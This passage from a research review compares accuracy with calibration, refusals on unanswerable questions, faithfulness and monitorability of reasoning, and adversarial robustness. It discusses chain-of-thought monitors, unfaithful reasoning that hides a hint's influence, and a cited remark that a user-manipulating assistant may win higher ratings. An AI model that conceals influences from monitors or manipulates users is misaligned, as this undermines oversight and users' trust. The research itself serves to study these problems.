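RLCR may still reduce accuracy slightly. When Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training on two other models, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, RLVR led by 0.4 and 0.9 points. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths instead, it led by 0.2. If the two methods were equally accurate, four comparisons would all favour the same one about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence. In a separate test by Tan and colleagues on a smaller Qwen model, the plain 0-or-1 reward beat RLCR's on nine of ten groups of questions, by 0.1 to 2.1 points. But another calibration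 reward in their study beat the plain reward on all three groups from one maths dataset, so some of these gaps may be variation between training runs.

Accuracy collapses if the reward for correctness is removed entirely. Damani and colleagues trained the finished RLVR model further on the Brier penalty alone. It began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and ended with 0% accuracy and a perfect ECE. Tan and colleagues found the same collapse on four datasets, with accuracy below 0.1%.

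Most of RLCR's gain came from its reward rather than from the analysis of its doubts that the RLCR model wrote before giving its confidence. Damani and colleagues tested this by swapping the two models' instructions. The RLVR model's ECE on HotpotQA improved only from 0.37 to 0.34 when the analysis was added, and the RLCR model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when it was removed.

A developer who wants to keep RLVR can instead train a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are correct. Damani and colleagues did this with another copy of Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy stayed at 63.0% because the first model still gave the answers. ECE fell to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, which is nearly as good as RLCR, but the method requires training and running two large models.

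### Training on maths

Damani and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They tested the results on three maths datasets and on five datasets from other subjects:

| Model | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
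| Supervised warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

Outside maths, RLVR made the base model more accurate but worse calibrated. Accuracy rose by 4.7 ± 1.8 points and the Brier score worsened by 0.04 ± 0.02, with the margins of error for the five datasets combined as if they were independent. Both changes exceed their margins of error, so the two metrics rank these models in opposite orders. However, this comparison is between RLVR and no further training. RLCR kept most of the accuracy gain and roughly halved the ECE.

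The last row of the table comes from an attempt to improve RLCR's analyses, which tended to be generic on maths problems. Damani and colleagues took 500 solutions from the base model and had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, write an analysis of the uncertainties in each. They trained the base model to imitate the solutions together with their analyses, then applied RLCR. The resulting model had the lowest ECE both on maths and outside it, but its accuracy outside maths was 8.7 points below RLVR's.

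Most of that loss came from a formatting fault. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently because it had trained so much on maths. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised its accuracy outside maths from 43.8% to 49.8%, while its ECE rose only from 0.18 to 0.21. The remaining 2.7 points of lost accuracy may reflect abilities that the model lost during the warm-up.

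### A larger accuracy cost on Qwen3-8B

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that methods like RLCR reduce accuracy by more than this. It describes training Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It first measures confidence by the probabilities the model gives its own words. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest, mean confidence rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but accuracy only reached 42.5%, up from 27.5%.

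Whether calibration got worse depends on how one measures it. The paper relies on positive calibration error (PCE), a variant of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. These are the averages over five maths tests:

| Model | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Word probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| GRPO | Word probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
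| Before training | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO (the proposed fix) | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |

GRPO improved ECE under both measures of confidence, but it improved PCE only with stated confidence and worsened it with word probabilities. By the paper's formula, PCE is the sum of some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, yet GRPO's PCE is 0.362 and its ECE is 0.248. The calculation must have differed from the formula, perhaps by averaging over only the overconfident answers.

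The drop in AUROC is firmer evidence of harm. After GRPO, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 for word probabilities and from 0.61 to 0.53 for stated confidence. Both kinds of confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, while accuracy rose by 11 points.

The paper also finds that earlier remedies lower accuracy. RLCR averaged 56.5% and GRPO 60.4%. However, the RLCR model had to state its confidence, and when the GRPO model had to do the same, its accuracy dropped to 57.4%, leaving a gap of 0.9 points, the same as on HotpotQA. RLCR was ahead on three of the five tests and behind on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have only 30 problems each. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that random seeds and sampling settings alone can move AIME scores by three to five points.

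In other results from the paper, RLCR was less accurate than GRPO on all three programming tests, and on all five maths tests with the larger Qwen3-14B, where the average gap was 4.5 points. Some of this may again be due to the prompt. The loss of accuracy may also depend on the model and the difficulty of the task, so a developer can't assume it will be as negligible as it was on HotpotQA.

DCPO, the proposed fix, rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, and it also gives the confidence a steadier target. Whether a single answer is right is a noisy measure of how likely the model was to succeed, so DCPO averages that result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) with the share of right answers among the eight the model gave to that question. If two of the eight were right, the target is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 for a right answer and (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125 for a wrong one.

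DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). Without separate rewards for accuracy and calibration, its accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258, which supports the paper's claim that the two goals interfere when a single reward covers both. Results were similar on Qwen3-14B, where DCPO averaged 64.5% on the maths tests and GRPO averaged 64.3%.

Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it penalizes absolute rather than squared distance from the target. Suppose the model in the example above can't tell which two of its eight answers are right. The target is then 0.125 three-quarters of the time, so the model minimizes its average penalty by stating 12.5%, even though its accuracy is 25%. If six of the eight were right, it would minimize the penalty by stating 87.5% instead of 75%. The reward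 therefore favors overly extreme confidence, though DCPO's low ECE suggests that this flaw did little harm in these tests.

### Answering more questions

ECE doesn't account for the questions a model declines to answer. Training can change both how often a model answers and how accurate its answers are, and overall accuracy mixes the two. To separate them, Tu and colleagues counted the factual questions each model left unanswered, then measured accuracy and ECE on the questions that all the models in a group had attempted.

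| Group | Model | Not attempted | Shared accuracy | Shared ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B | RL-Reasoning-14B | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B | RL-Reasoning-32B | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
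| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The groups used question sets of different sizes, so the counts are comparable only within a group.

At 14 billion parameters, the reasoning models left about a tenth as many questions unanswered as the ordinary instruction-following model. On the questions that all the models answered, the reasoning models were less accurate and worse calibrated, so both metrics indicate that reasoning training did harm. A fall in accuracy from 12.5% to 10.0% is more than chance would explain if there were at least about 1,200 of these questions. The reasoning models could still be more accurate over all questions. If they got 5% of the thousand or so questions that only they answered right, they would gain about 50 right answers, along with nearly a thousand wrong ones.

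Reinforcement learning may not be the cause of this. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was trained by supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and it already shows the whole drop in abstentions. The model trained with reinforcement learning abstains about as often. The 32B group shows the same pattern in abstentions, with almost no change in shared accuracy.

The DeepSeek pair is a counterexample. R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason with reinforcement learning, also abstained much less than V3, but it was seven points more accurate on the shared questions and had a much lower ECE. Higher accuracy can lower ECE by itself, as it did for RLVR on HotpotQA, but R1 was probably also less confident than V3. If both models were overconfident throughout, which is likely at such low accuracy, each one's mean confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 77% for V3 and 66% for R1. By the same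 calculation, mean confidence at 14B rose from 72% to about 79% while accuracy fell.

Training a model to reason does not have to make it worse calibrated. Tu and colleagues associate R1's better calibration with DeepSeek's larger scale, but this is a single pair of released models, and they may differ in more than size and reinforcement learning. R1's calibration gain also covers only the questions that both models attempted. Tu and colleagues describe R1's accuracy as modest on the questions it attempted and V3 did not, and V3's abstentions may have been the safer response to those questions.

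### The hallucination tax

A lower abstention count is bad only if the model should have abstained. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this with unanswerable questions, which they made by having OpenAI's o3-mini edit competition maths problems, for instance by deleting a necessary number. They then applied RLVR to four small open models, using ordinary problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply never earned a reward, because every training problem had an answer.

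All four models became less likely to refuse unanswerable questions after training. On a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% after. Shi and colleagues call this drop the hallucination tax. The models' average refusal rates on such questions were already low before training, at 20% or less.

The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and to reward "I don't know" on those. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

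| Test | Ordinary RLVR | With 10% unanswerable problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K (school maths) | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy, AMC 2023 (contest maths) | 57% | 50% |

The metrics clearly rank these two training methods in opposite orders. The methods share a starting model and an algorithm, and differ only in a tenth of the training problems and the reward for those problems. GSM8K has 1,320 questions, so a five-point drop is about four standard errors. The AMC result is much less certain because that test has only 40 problems. Across the four models and five maths tests, accuracy changes ranged from a two-point gain to a ten-point loss.

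Some of the lost accuracy may come from faulty training data. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of o3-mini's edits by hand and found that 87% met their standard. If some of the other 13% were still solvable, the reward trained the model to give up on problems it could have answered.

The right proportion of unanswerable problems also varied by model. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely learned to refuse when 10% of problems were unanswerable, yet its AMC score fell by ten points. At 30%, it refused about nine in ten unanswerable problems, and its average accuracy changed little. Raising the proportion to 50% cut Qwen2.5-7B's average maths accuracy from about 55% to 45%.

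The model had learned to refuse only on maths, but it also refused 99% of the factual questions. All the factual questions in the study were unanswerable, so a model that refused every factual question, answerable or not, would have scored 100%.

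## Experiments on accuracy and faithful reasoning

A model's written reasoning can contain mistakes even when its final answer is right. It can also be correct but unfaithful, meaning that it has little to do with how the model reached the answer. Someone who knows the subject can find mistakes by reading, but detecting unfaithfulness requires an intervention, such as planting a hint in the prompt or inserting a mistake into the reasoning.

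### Process and outcome feedback

Outcome feedback scores only the final answer, as RLVR does, while process feedback covers the steps leading to it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. The process method was supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's worked solutions. The outcome method used only five of those solutions, as examples in the prompt. The researchers repeatedly had the model generate 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on the ones that ended in the right answer.

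Annotators then checked the reasoning for 200 correctly answered problems per model. Trace error is the share of these with at least one wrong step. At test time each model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked the final one.

| Training | Picked by | Wrong final answer | Trace error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
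| Process, then outcome | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Outcome | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Outcome, through the reward model | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

With majority voting, the outcome and process methods differ by 1.2 points on final answers, which is less than one standard error on 1,319 test problems. Their trace errors differ by 8.4 points, or a bit over two standard errors. The annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, but the outcome model had the higher trace error whether one annotator or both had to flag a mistake. Process feedback is therefore better on trace error, while the difference in accuracy is too small to prefer either method, so the two metrics don't rank the methods in opposite orders. Adding outcome training to process training comes closer to such a reversal because it improved final answers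 and raised trace error, but the rise of 0.7 points is well within the noise.

One of the outcome model's solutions gives an example of trace error. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model's answer of 12 is correct, but its reasoning includes the statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

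Uesato and colleagues trained the reward model in the last row of the table only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Surprisingly, its predictions for individual steps matched human judgements of those steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that learning to recognise a bad step is easier than working out the answer. Training the language model against this reward model instead of directly against the answers cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Labels on final answers can therefore lead to reasoning with fairly few errors, at least in school maths.

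Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where the result can be checked reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere. Outcome feedback suits chip design, for example, because power consumption and area can be measured directly. In education, students need to see correct steps, and a right answer with a muddled explanation may do more harm than good. Outcome labels also require less writing, at one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for a worked solution. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of feedback to diverge more outside maths, where a bad process can produce a good score, as when an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

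### Later comparisons with reinforcement learning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained one copy of the open model Qwen3-4B-Base with an outcome reward and another with a reward model that marks the whole solution against a rubric written for that problem. They gave each trained copy up to 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem and counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and sound reasoning. The outcome-trained model solved 26.7% of the problems, and the rubric-trained model solved 62.6%.

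The rubric method rewards roughly what this strict count measures, so a gain there is expected. But the rubric model also did better on the ordinary count, which ignores the reasoning. Adding the gaps that Mang and colleagues report between the two counts to the strict scores gives ordinary scores of about 58% for the outcome model and 84% for the rubric model. However, this test allows a thousand tries, which few people give a model.

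*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a plausible reason why grading the reasoning might improve accuracy. In 1,000 solutions from a Qwen3-8B model, 18.2% of the steps in correctly answered problems were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in wrongly answered problems were right. A single reward for the whole response reinforces the wrong steps in the first group and discourages the right ones in the second. Rewarding each step separately raised scores on six benchmarks and on the paper's measure of reasoning quality.

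Outcome rewards can still produce better reasoning than no reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR to its base model, also counting a success only when both the answer and the reasoning were right. The RLVR model did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

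Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K with several rewards. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculation matched one in the reference solution, with a penalty for running too long. They measured accuracy on the full test set but checked the reasoning on only 45 problems.

| Reward | Accuracy | Logically sound reasoning | Extra steps compared with the reference |
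| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 18 of 45 | 3.6 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 10 of 45 | 6.5 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 27 of 45 | 3.5 |

The process reward gave higher accuracy but worse reasoning than the outcome reward. The paper's results contradict its abstract, which says the process reward also gave better reasoning. The accuracy gap is far larger than the noise. The reasoning gap, 18 against 10, is a little under two standard errors, so the two metrics probably rank the rewards in opposite orders, but this is not established.

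This may be because the process reward scores matching calculations one at a time, so a model can score well while repeating or contradicting itself between correct sums. Palandye and colleagues found long solutions with duplicated steps. Giving the final answer a 10% weight seems to have fixed most of this. Accuracy with the mixed reward was 2.6 points lower than with the process reward, which could be chance, but the reasoning was sound nearly three times as often. Developers therefore can't assume that every reward on reasoning steps will improve them.

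### Right answers that don't come from the reasoning

Mang and colleagues also studied correct answers that don't follow from the model's reasoning. In some flawed solutions, which they call "Miracle Steps", the model flounders and then abruptly writes down the correct result. They made the model answer the same problems without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for other flawed solutions. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 blind guesses would include the correct one about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some answers in pretraining, and in these cases the steps are unfaithful as well as wrong.

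Usually the steps give no such clue. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used three main tests that work even when the reasoning looks fine:

- **Hints.** The researchers add a remark that the user thinks a certain wrong option is correct. If accuracy falls and the reasoning never mentions the remark, something outside the written steps influenced the answer.
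- **Truncation.** They cut the reasoning off after each step in turn and ask for the answer. If the model already gives its final answer after one step out of six, it probably didn't need the other five.
- **Corruption.** They have the model insert a mistake into one step, continue the reasoning from there, and answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been relying on that step.

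Truncation and corruption tests can both make a model look less faithful than it is. A model will keep its answer if it corrects the planted mistake, or if it reasons faithfully about a question it could have answered without reasoning. The hint test avoids this problem, but it covers only the influences that researchers think to plant.

### Question decomposition

Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied these tests to three ways of prompting one Anthropic model already trained with RLHF. This compares prompts rather than training methods, but it shows whether accuracy and faithfulness can conflict in the same model.

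In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model is prompted to reason step by step. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it is prompted to write its reasoning as a series of subquestions and answers. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it would write and answer a subquestion about when each band formed, then compare the dates. Factored decomposition also uses subquestions, but the model answers each one in a fresh context that doesn't include the original question. It then receives the original question and the collected answers.

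| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corruption (higher is more faithful) | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong hint (lower is more faithful) | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

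Ordinary chain of thought is more accurate than factored decomposition but scores worse on all three faithfulness tests. The accuracy gap is nearly three standard errors on 1,200 questions, so accuracy and faithfulness do rank these prompts in opposite orders. Prompting the same model with examples but no reasoning gave 79.7% accuracy, so factored decomposition keeps only a third of the accuracy that ordinary chain of thought adds.

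The separate contexts probably caused both effects. A user's wrong suggestion can't influence the answer to a subquestion if the model doesn't see the suggestion while answering. But the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own, and then couldn't answer them.

On the truncation and corruption tests, the three prompts rank in the reverse of their order on accuracy. On the hints test they don't, because chain-of-thought decomposition does worst. Chain-of-thought decomposition is about as accurate as ordinary chain of thought, with a difference of about five questions, and whether its reasoning is more faithful depends on the test. Radhakrishnan and colleagues average the tests and conclude that its reasoning is more faithful, but someone worried mainly about models that flatter their users would reasonably give the hints test more weight and conclude the opposite.

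They thought further training might produce a method that is better on both accuracy and faithfulness. They tested only one model and four sets of multiple-choice questions, so the size of the trade-off in other settings is unknown.

### Monitorability during RLVR

RLVR doesn't reward a model for revealing what influenced its answer, but researchers had noticed that models often become easier to monitor early in RLVR training. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested how general this is. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on maths, code, science, instruction following, or mixtures of these. Training on the instruction-following data rewards the model for meeting constraints in the prompt.

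Most of their tests plant a hint in the prompt. A second language model, the monitor, then reads the reasoning and tries to detect the hint's influence. The monitorability score is

$$\text{share of real cases flagged} \times \text{share of other cases correctly passed}$$

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. One that flags at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a useful baseline because many of the scores in this study lie between 0.2 and 0.5.

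| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gain compares the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps with the starting model, so random variation alone would make it positive. The differences between rows are more informative. Science gave the smallest gain, and for Qwen3-4B it made reasoning about code much harder to monitor.

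On Qwen3-4B, ranking the training data by monitorability gave roughly the opposite order from ranking it by benchmark performance. Training on instruction-following data alone gave a peak monitorability of 0.60, against 0.54 for the mixture without it. But average benchmark performance rose during training in most runs, and did not in the runs on instruction-following data alone. The smaller model showed no such conflict, because the mixture without instruction-following data also had higher monitorability, at 0.42 against 0.39.

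A developer may not have to choose between them. Training on all four kinds of data raised the peak to 0.63 on Qwen3-4B and 0.50 on the smaller model. Leaving instruction following until after the other three raised it further, to 0.64 and 0.57, but those runs lasted 1,200 steps instead of 800, so the order of training may not be the cause.

Xiong and colleagues also trained the smaller model on maths with different limits on response length. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved performance but lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. They suggest that longer reasoning is more diffuse and harder to follow. This result is only weak evidence about length penalties, which reduce the reward for long responses. Such a penalty rewards a model for leaving things out even when its response is well under the limit, and a mention of the hint might be among the first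 things it omits.

It is also unclear how well these scores measure faithfulness. Xiong and colleagues looked at attention, which is roughly how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text as it writes. Monitorability rose as the model attended more to the prompt, and it tended to be lower when the answer attended more to the reasoning. This is worrying because a hint in the prompt could then shape the reasoning and the answer separately. The reasoning would mention the hint and the monitor would detect it, even if the answer didn't depend on the reasoning.

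To check, they replaced the conclusion at the end of the reasoning with a different one and recorded whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that did well on monitorability mostly did well on this test too. For the smaller model, the two measures agreed less consistently outside maths.

### Training directly for faithfulness

Developers could reward faithful reasoning directly, but they would have to choose a test to measure it. Sun, Wang and colleagues built a framework called FaithMATE to see whether gains on one test carry over to others, described in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026). They sampled several chains of thought for each question and scored them on a single faithfulness metric. They then trained the model either by supervised fine-tuning on the best chain or by direct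 preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the best chain to the worst without a separate reward model.

The experiments used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, two sets of multiple-choice questions and six metrics. Four of the metrics alter the reasoning by truncating it, adding a mistake, replacing it with filler such as dots, or paraphrasing it. The fifth compares the words of the question that mattered for the reasoning with those that mattered for the answer. The sixth, parametric faithfulness, makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes.

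Training on one of the four alteration metrics improved a given other metric in 96 of 144 combinations of model, dataset and training method. About 72 would improve by chance if training had no effect on the other metrics, so the gains carry over to some extent, but not in a third of cases. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense, because a model passes the paraphrasing test by keeping its answer when the wording changes and passes the other three by changing its answer when the reasoning is damaged. Training a model to react to changes in its reasoning may make it react to harmless ones too.

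Parametric faithfulness was a better target. Training on it improved the other metrics in 47 of 55 combinations, so Sun and colleagues recommend it to anyone who can optimise only one metric. But it is hard to use on maths or code, because making a model unlearn a number or an operator also harms its performance on unrelated problems.

Accuracy rose in every configuration on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, by an average of 7.8 points with supervised fine-tuning and 6.3 with DPO. It barely changed on LogiQA, a harder set of logic questions. The baseline is the model before any of this training, so practice on the task might account for some of the gain. But the results show no sign of the trade-off that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found when comparing prompts.

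The faithfulness metrics disagree with each other, which complicates comparisons of training methods. If method A is more accurate and method B scores higher on one of these faithfulness tests, A could easily score higher than B on another.

### Whether larger models reason less faithfully

A well-known claim about model size is open to similar doubt. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) describes the original study, in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They took a high rate as evidence of unfaithfulness, since the model evidently didn't need its reasoning. In one family of Anthropic models, the 13-billion-parameter model looked more faithful than the larger ones, and also the most faithful overall. If that holds generally, picking the most accurate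 model means accepting less faithful explanations.

Bentham and colleagues repeated the measurement on three families of open models and partly reproduced the pattern. Llama 2 models changed their answers less as their size increased from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the Pythia family, the most faithful model had around 1 billion parameters, not 13 billion.

Bentham and colleagues also found a flaw in how the metric scores small models. Weak models often favour a particular letter, so they give the same answer with and without reasoning for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. To correct for this, the researchers divided the score by how often a model picks the same letter after the answer options are shuffled. The corrected score tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit), and they concluded that the metric may measure little more than accuracy.

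However, the correction produces much of that link by itself. Take three invented models answering questions with four options:

| Model | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected unfaithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 100% | 25% | 4 |
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |

When the answer options are reordered, a model that knows the answer picks it under its new letter, so it keeps the same letter only a quarter of the time. The correction divides the unfaithfulness score by that fraction, which makes the model look four times as unfaithful as one that guesses. Before the correction, the score was almost unrelated to accuracy (R² = 0.025). The strong correlation after the correction is therefore a good reason to distrust the corrected score, but a weaker reason to distrust the original.

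Accuracy alone can affect the original metric, because a model that is right 95% of the time both with and without reasoning must give the same answer at least 90% of the time, however faithful its reasoning is. Bentham and colleagues suggest that larger models may hold in their weights what smaller ones have to write out. If so, the Llama 2 results show that larger models depend less on their written reasoning for these questions, but not that the reasoning is misleading. The lower dependence still matters to anyone who plans to monitor that reasoning.

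The choice of test affects whether easy questions count for or against a model. Xiong and colleagues found reasoning more monitorable on easier tasks, perhaps because on hard tasks a model relies on the hint without explaining how. Lanham and colleagues' measure treats a model's ability to answer without reasoning as evidence of unfaithfulness, so easy questions count against the model. A model that knows the answer immediately, then writes a correct solution that openly mentions the user's hint, would do badly on Lanham and colleagues' measure but could do well on Xiong and colleagues'.

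## Experiments on accuracy and robustness

Robustness is easier to score than faithfulness. Researchers alter the inputs, or collect new ones from a different source, and count how many the model gets right. Each model then has two accuracy figures, one for ordinary inputs (its clean accuracy) and one for the altered or new inputs. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

### Adversarial training

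The standard method for resisting attacks comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr]$$

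Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change, which can alter no pixel by more than ε. For each batch of training images, the procedure is:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed range around each image.
2. Work out whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, and move every pixel one small step in that direction.
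3. Bring back to the limit any pixel that has moved further than ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Yang and colleagues compared the same limit, expressed as 0.031 (8/255), with the gaps between classes.

The search could miss the worst change. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five images. The end points were far apart but had very similar losses, so more searching of this kind would probably not find a much worse image. Networks trained on images changed in a single large step learned to withstand that one-step attack but had no resistance to the longer search.

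On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 95.2% and adversarial training 87.3%. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly, while an ordinary network typically gets almost none right. The two metrics therefore rank the methods in opposite orders by a wide margin. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, and the robust network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack. Very small networks learned nothing from adversarial training and gave every image the same label, although ordinary training worked on them.

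### How far the gap has closed

The RobustBench leaderboard tests published classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. These are some of its CIFAR-10 entries. In the network names, WRN stands for wide residual network, and the two numbers give its depth and width.

| Entry | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | WRN-28-10 | none | 94.8% | 0.0% |
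| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| *Uncovering the Limits*, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| *Uncovering the Limits*, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | yes | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| *Better Diffusion Models*, 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Top entry, 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

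The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary training and the leading robust method has shrunk from 7.7 points to 1.1. That is more than three standard errors on 10,000 test images, so the two metrics still disagree. Robust training probably lowers accuracy by more than 1.1 points, because the leading robust network is much larger than the ordinary one and was trained on far more images. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on as many images, would probably be more accurate than the one used in this comparison.

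More data produced the largest gains in clean accuracy. In the two 2020 entries, which come from the same paper and use the same network, adding images raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and accuracy under attack by 8.7. Larger networks mainly improved accuracy under attack. In a 2021 paper, three networks of increasing size, each trained with 100 million synthetic images, reached 58.5%, 63.4% and 66.1% accuracy under attack, while their clean accuracy stayed between 87% and 89%.

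Better training objectives have also mainly improved resistance to attack. TRADES was nine points more accurate under attack than Mądry and colleagues' method on the same network, but two points less accurate on clean images. A 2024 objective reached 85.3% clean accuracy and 57.1% under attack on that network without added images, beating TRADES on both metrics but remaining below the 2018 entry on clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports an objective that improves both metrics on three sets of small images. But the comparison is with earlier forms of adversarial training, so it doesn't show that a network can become robust without losing clean accuracy.

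Two entries on the leaderboard beat its ordinary network on both metrics, with 95.2% clean accuracy and 68% to 70% accuracy under attack. Each combines a robust network with a separate, accurate one. But the ordinary network is a weak baseline, because the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10.

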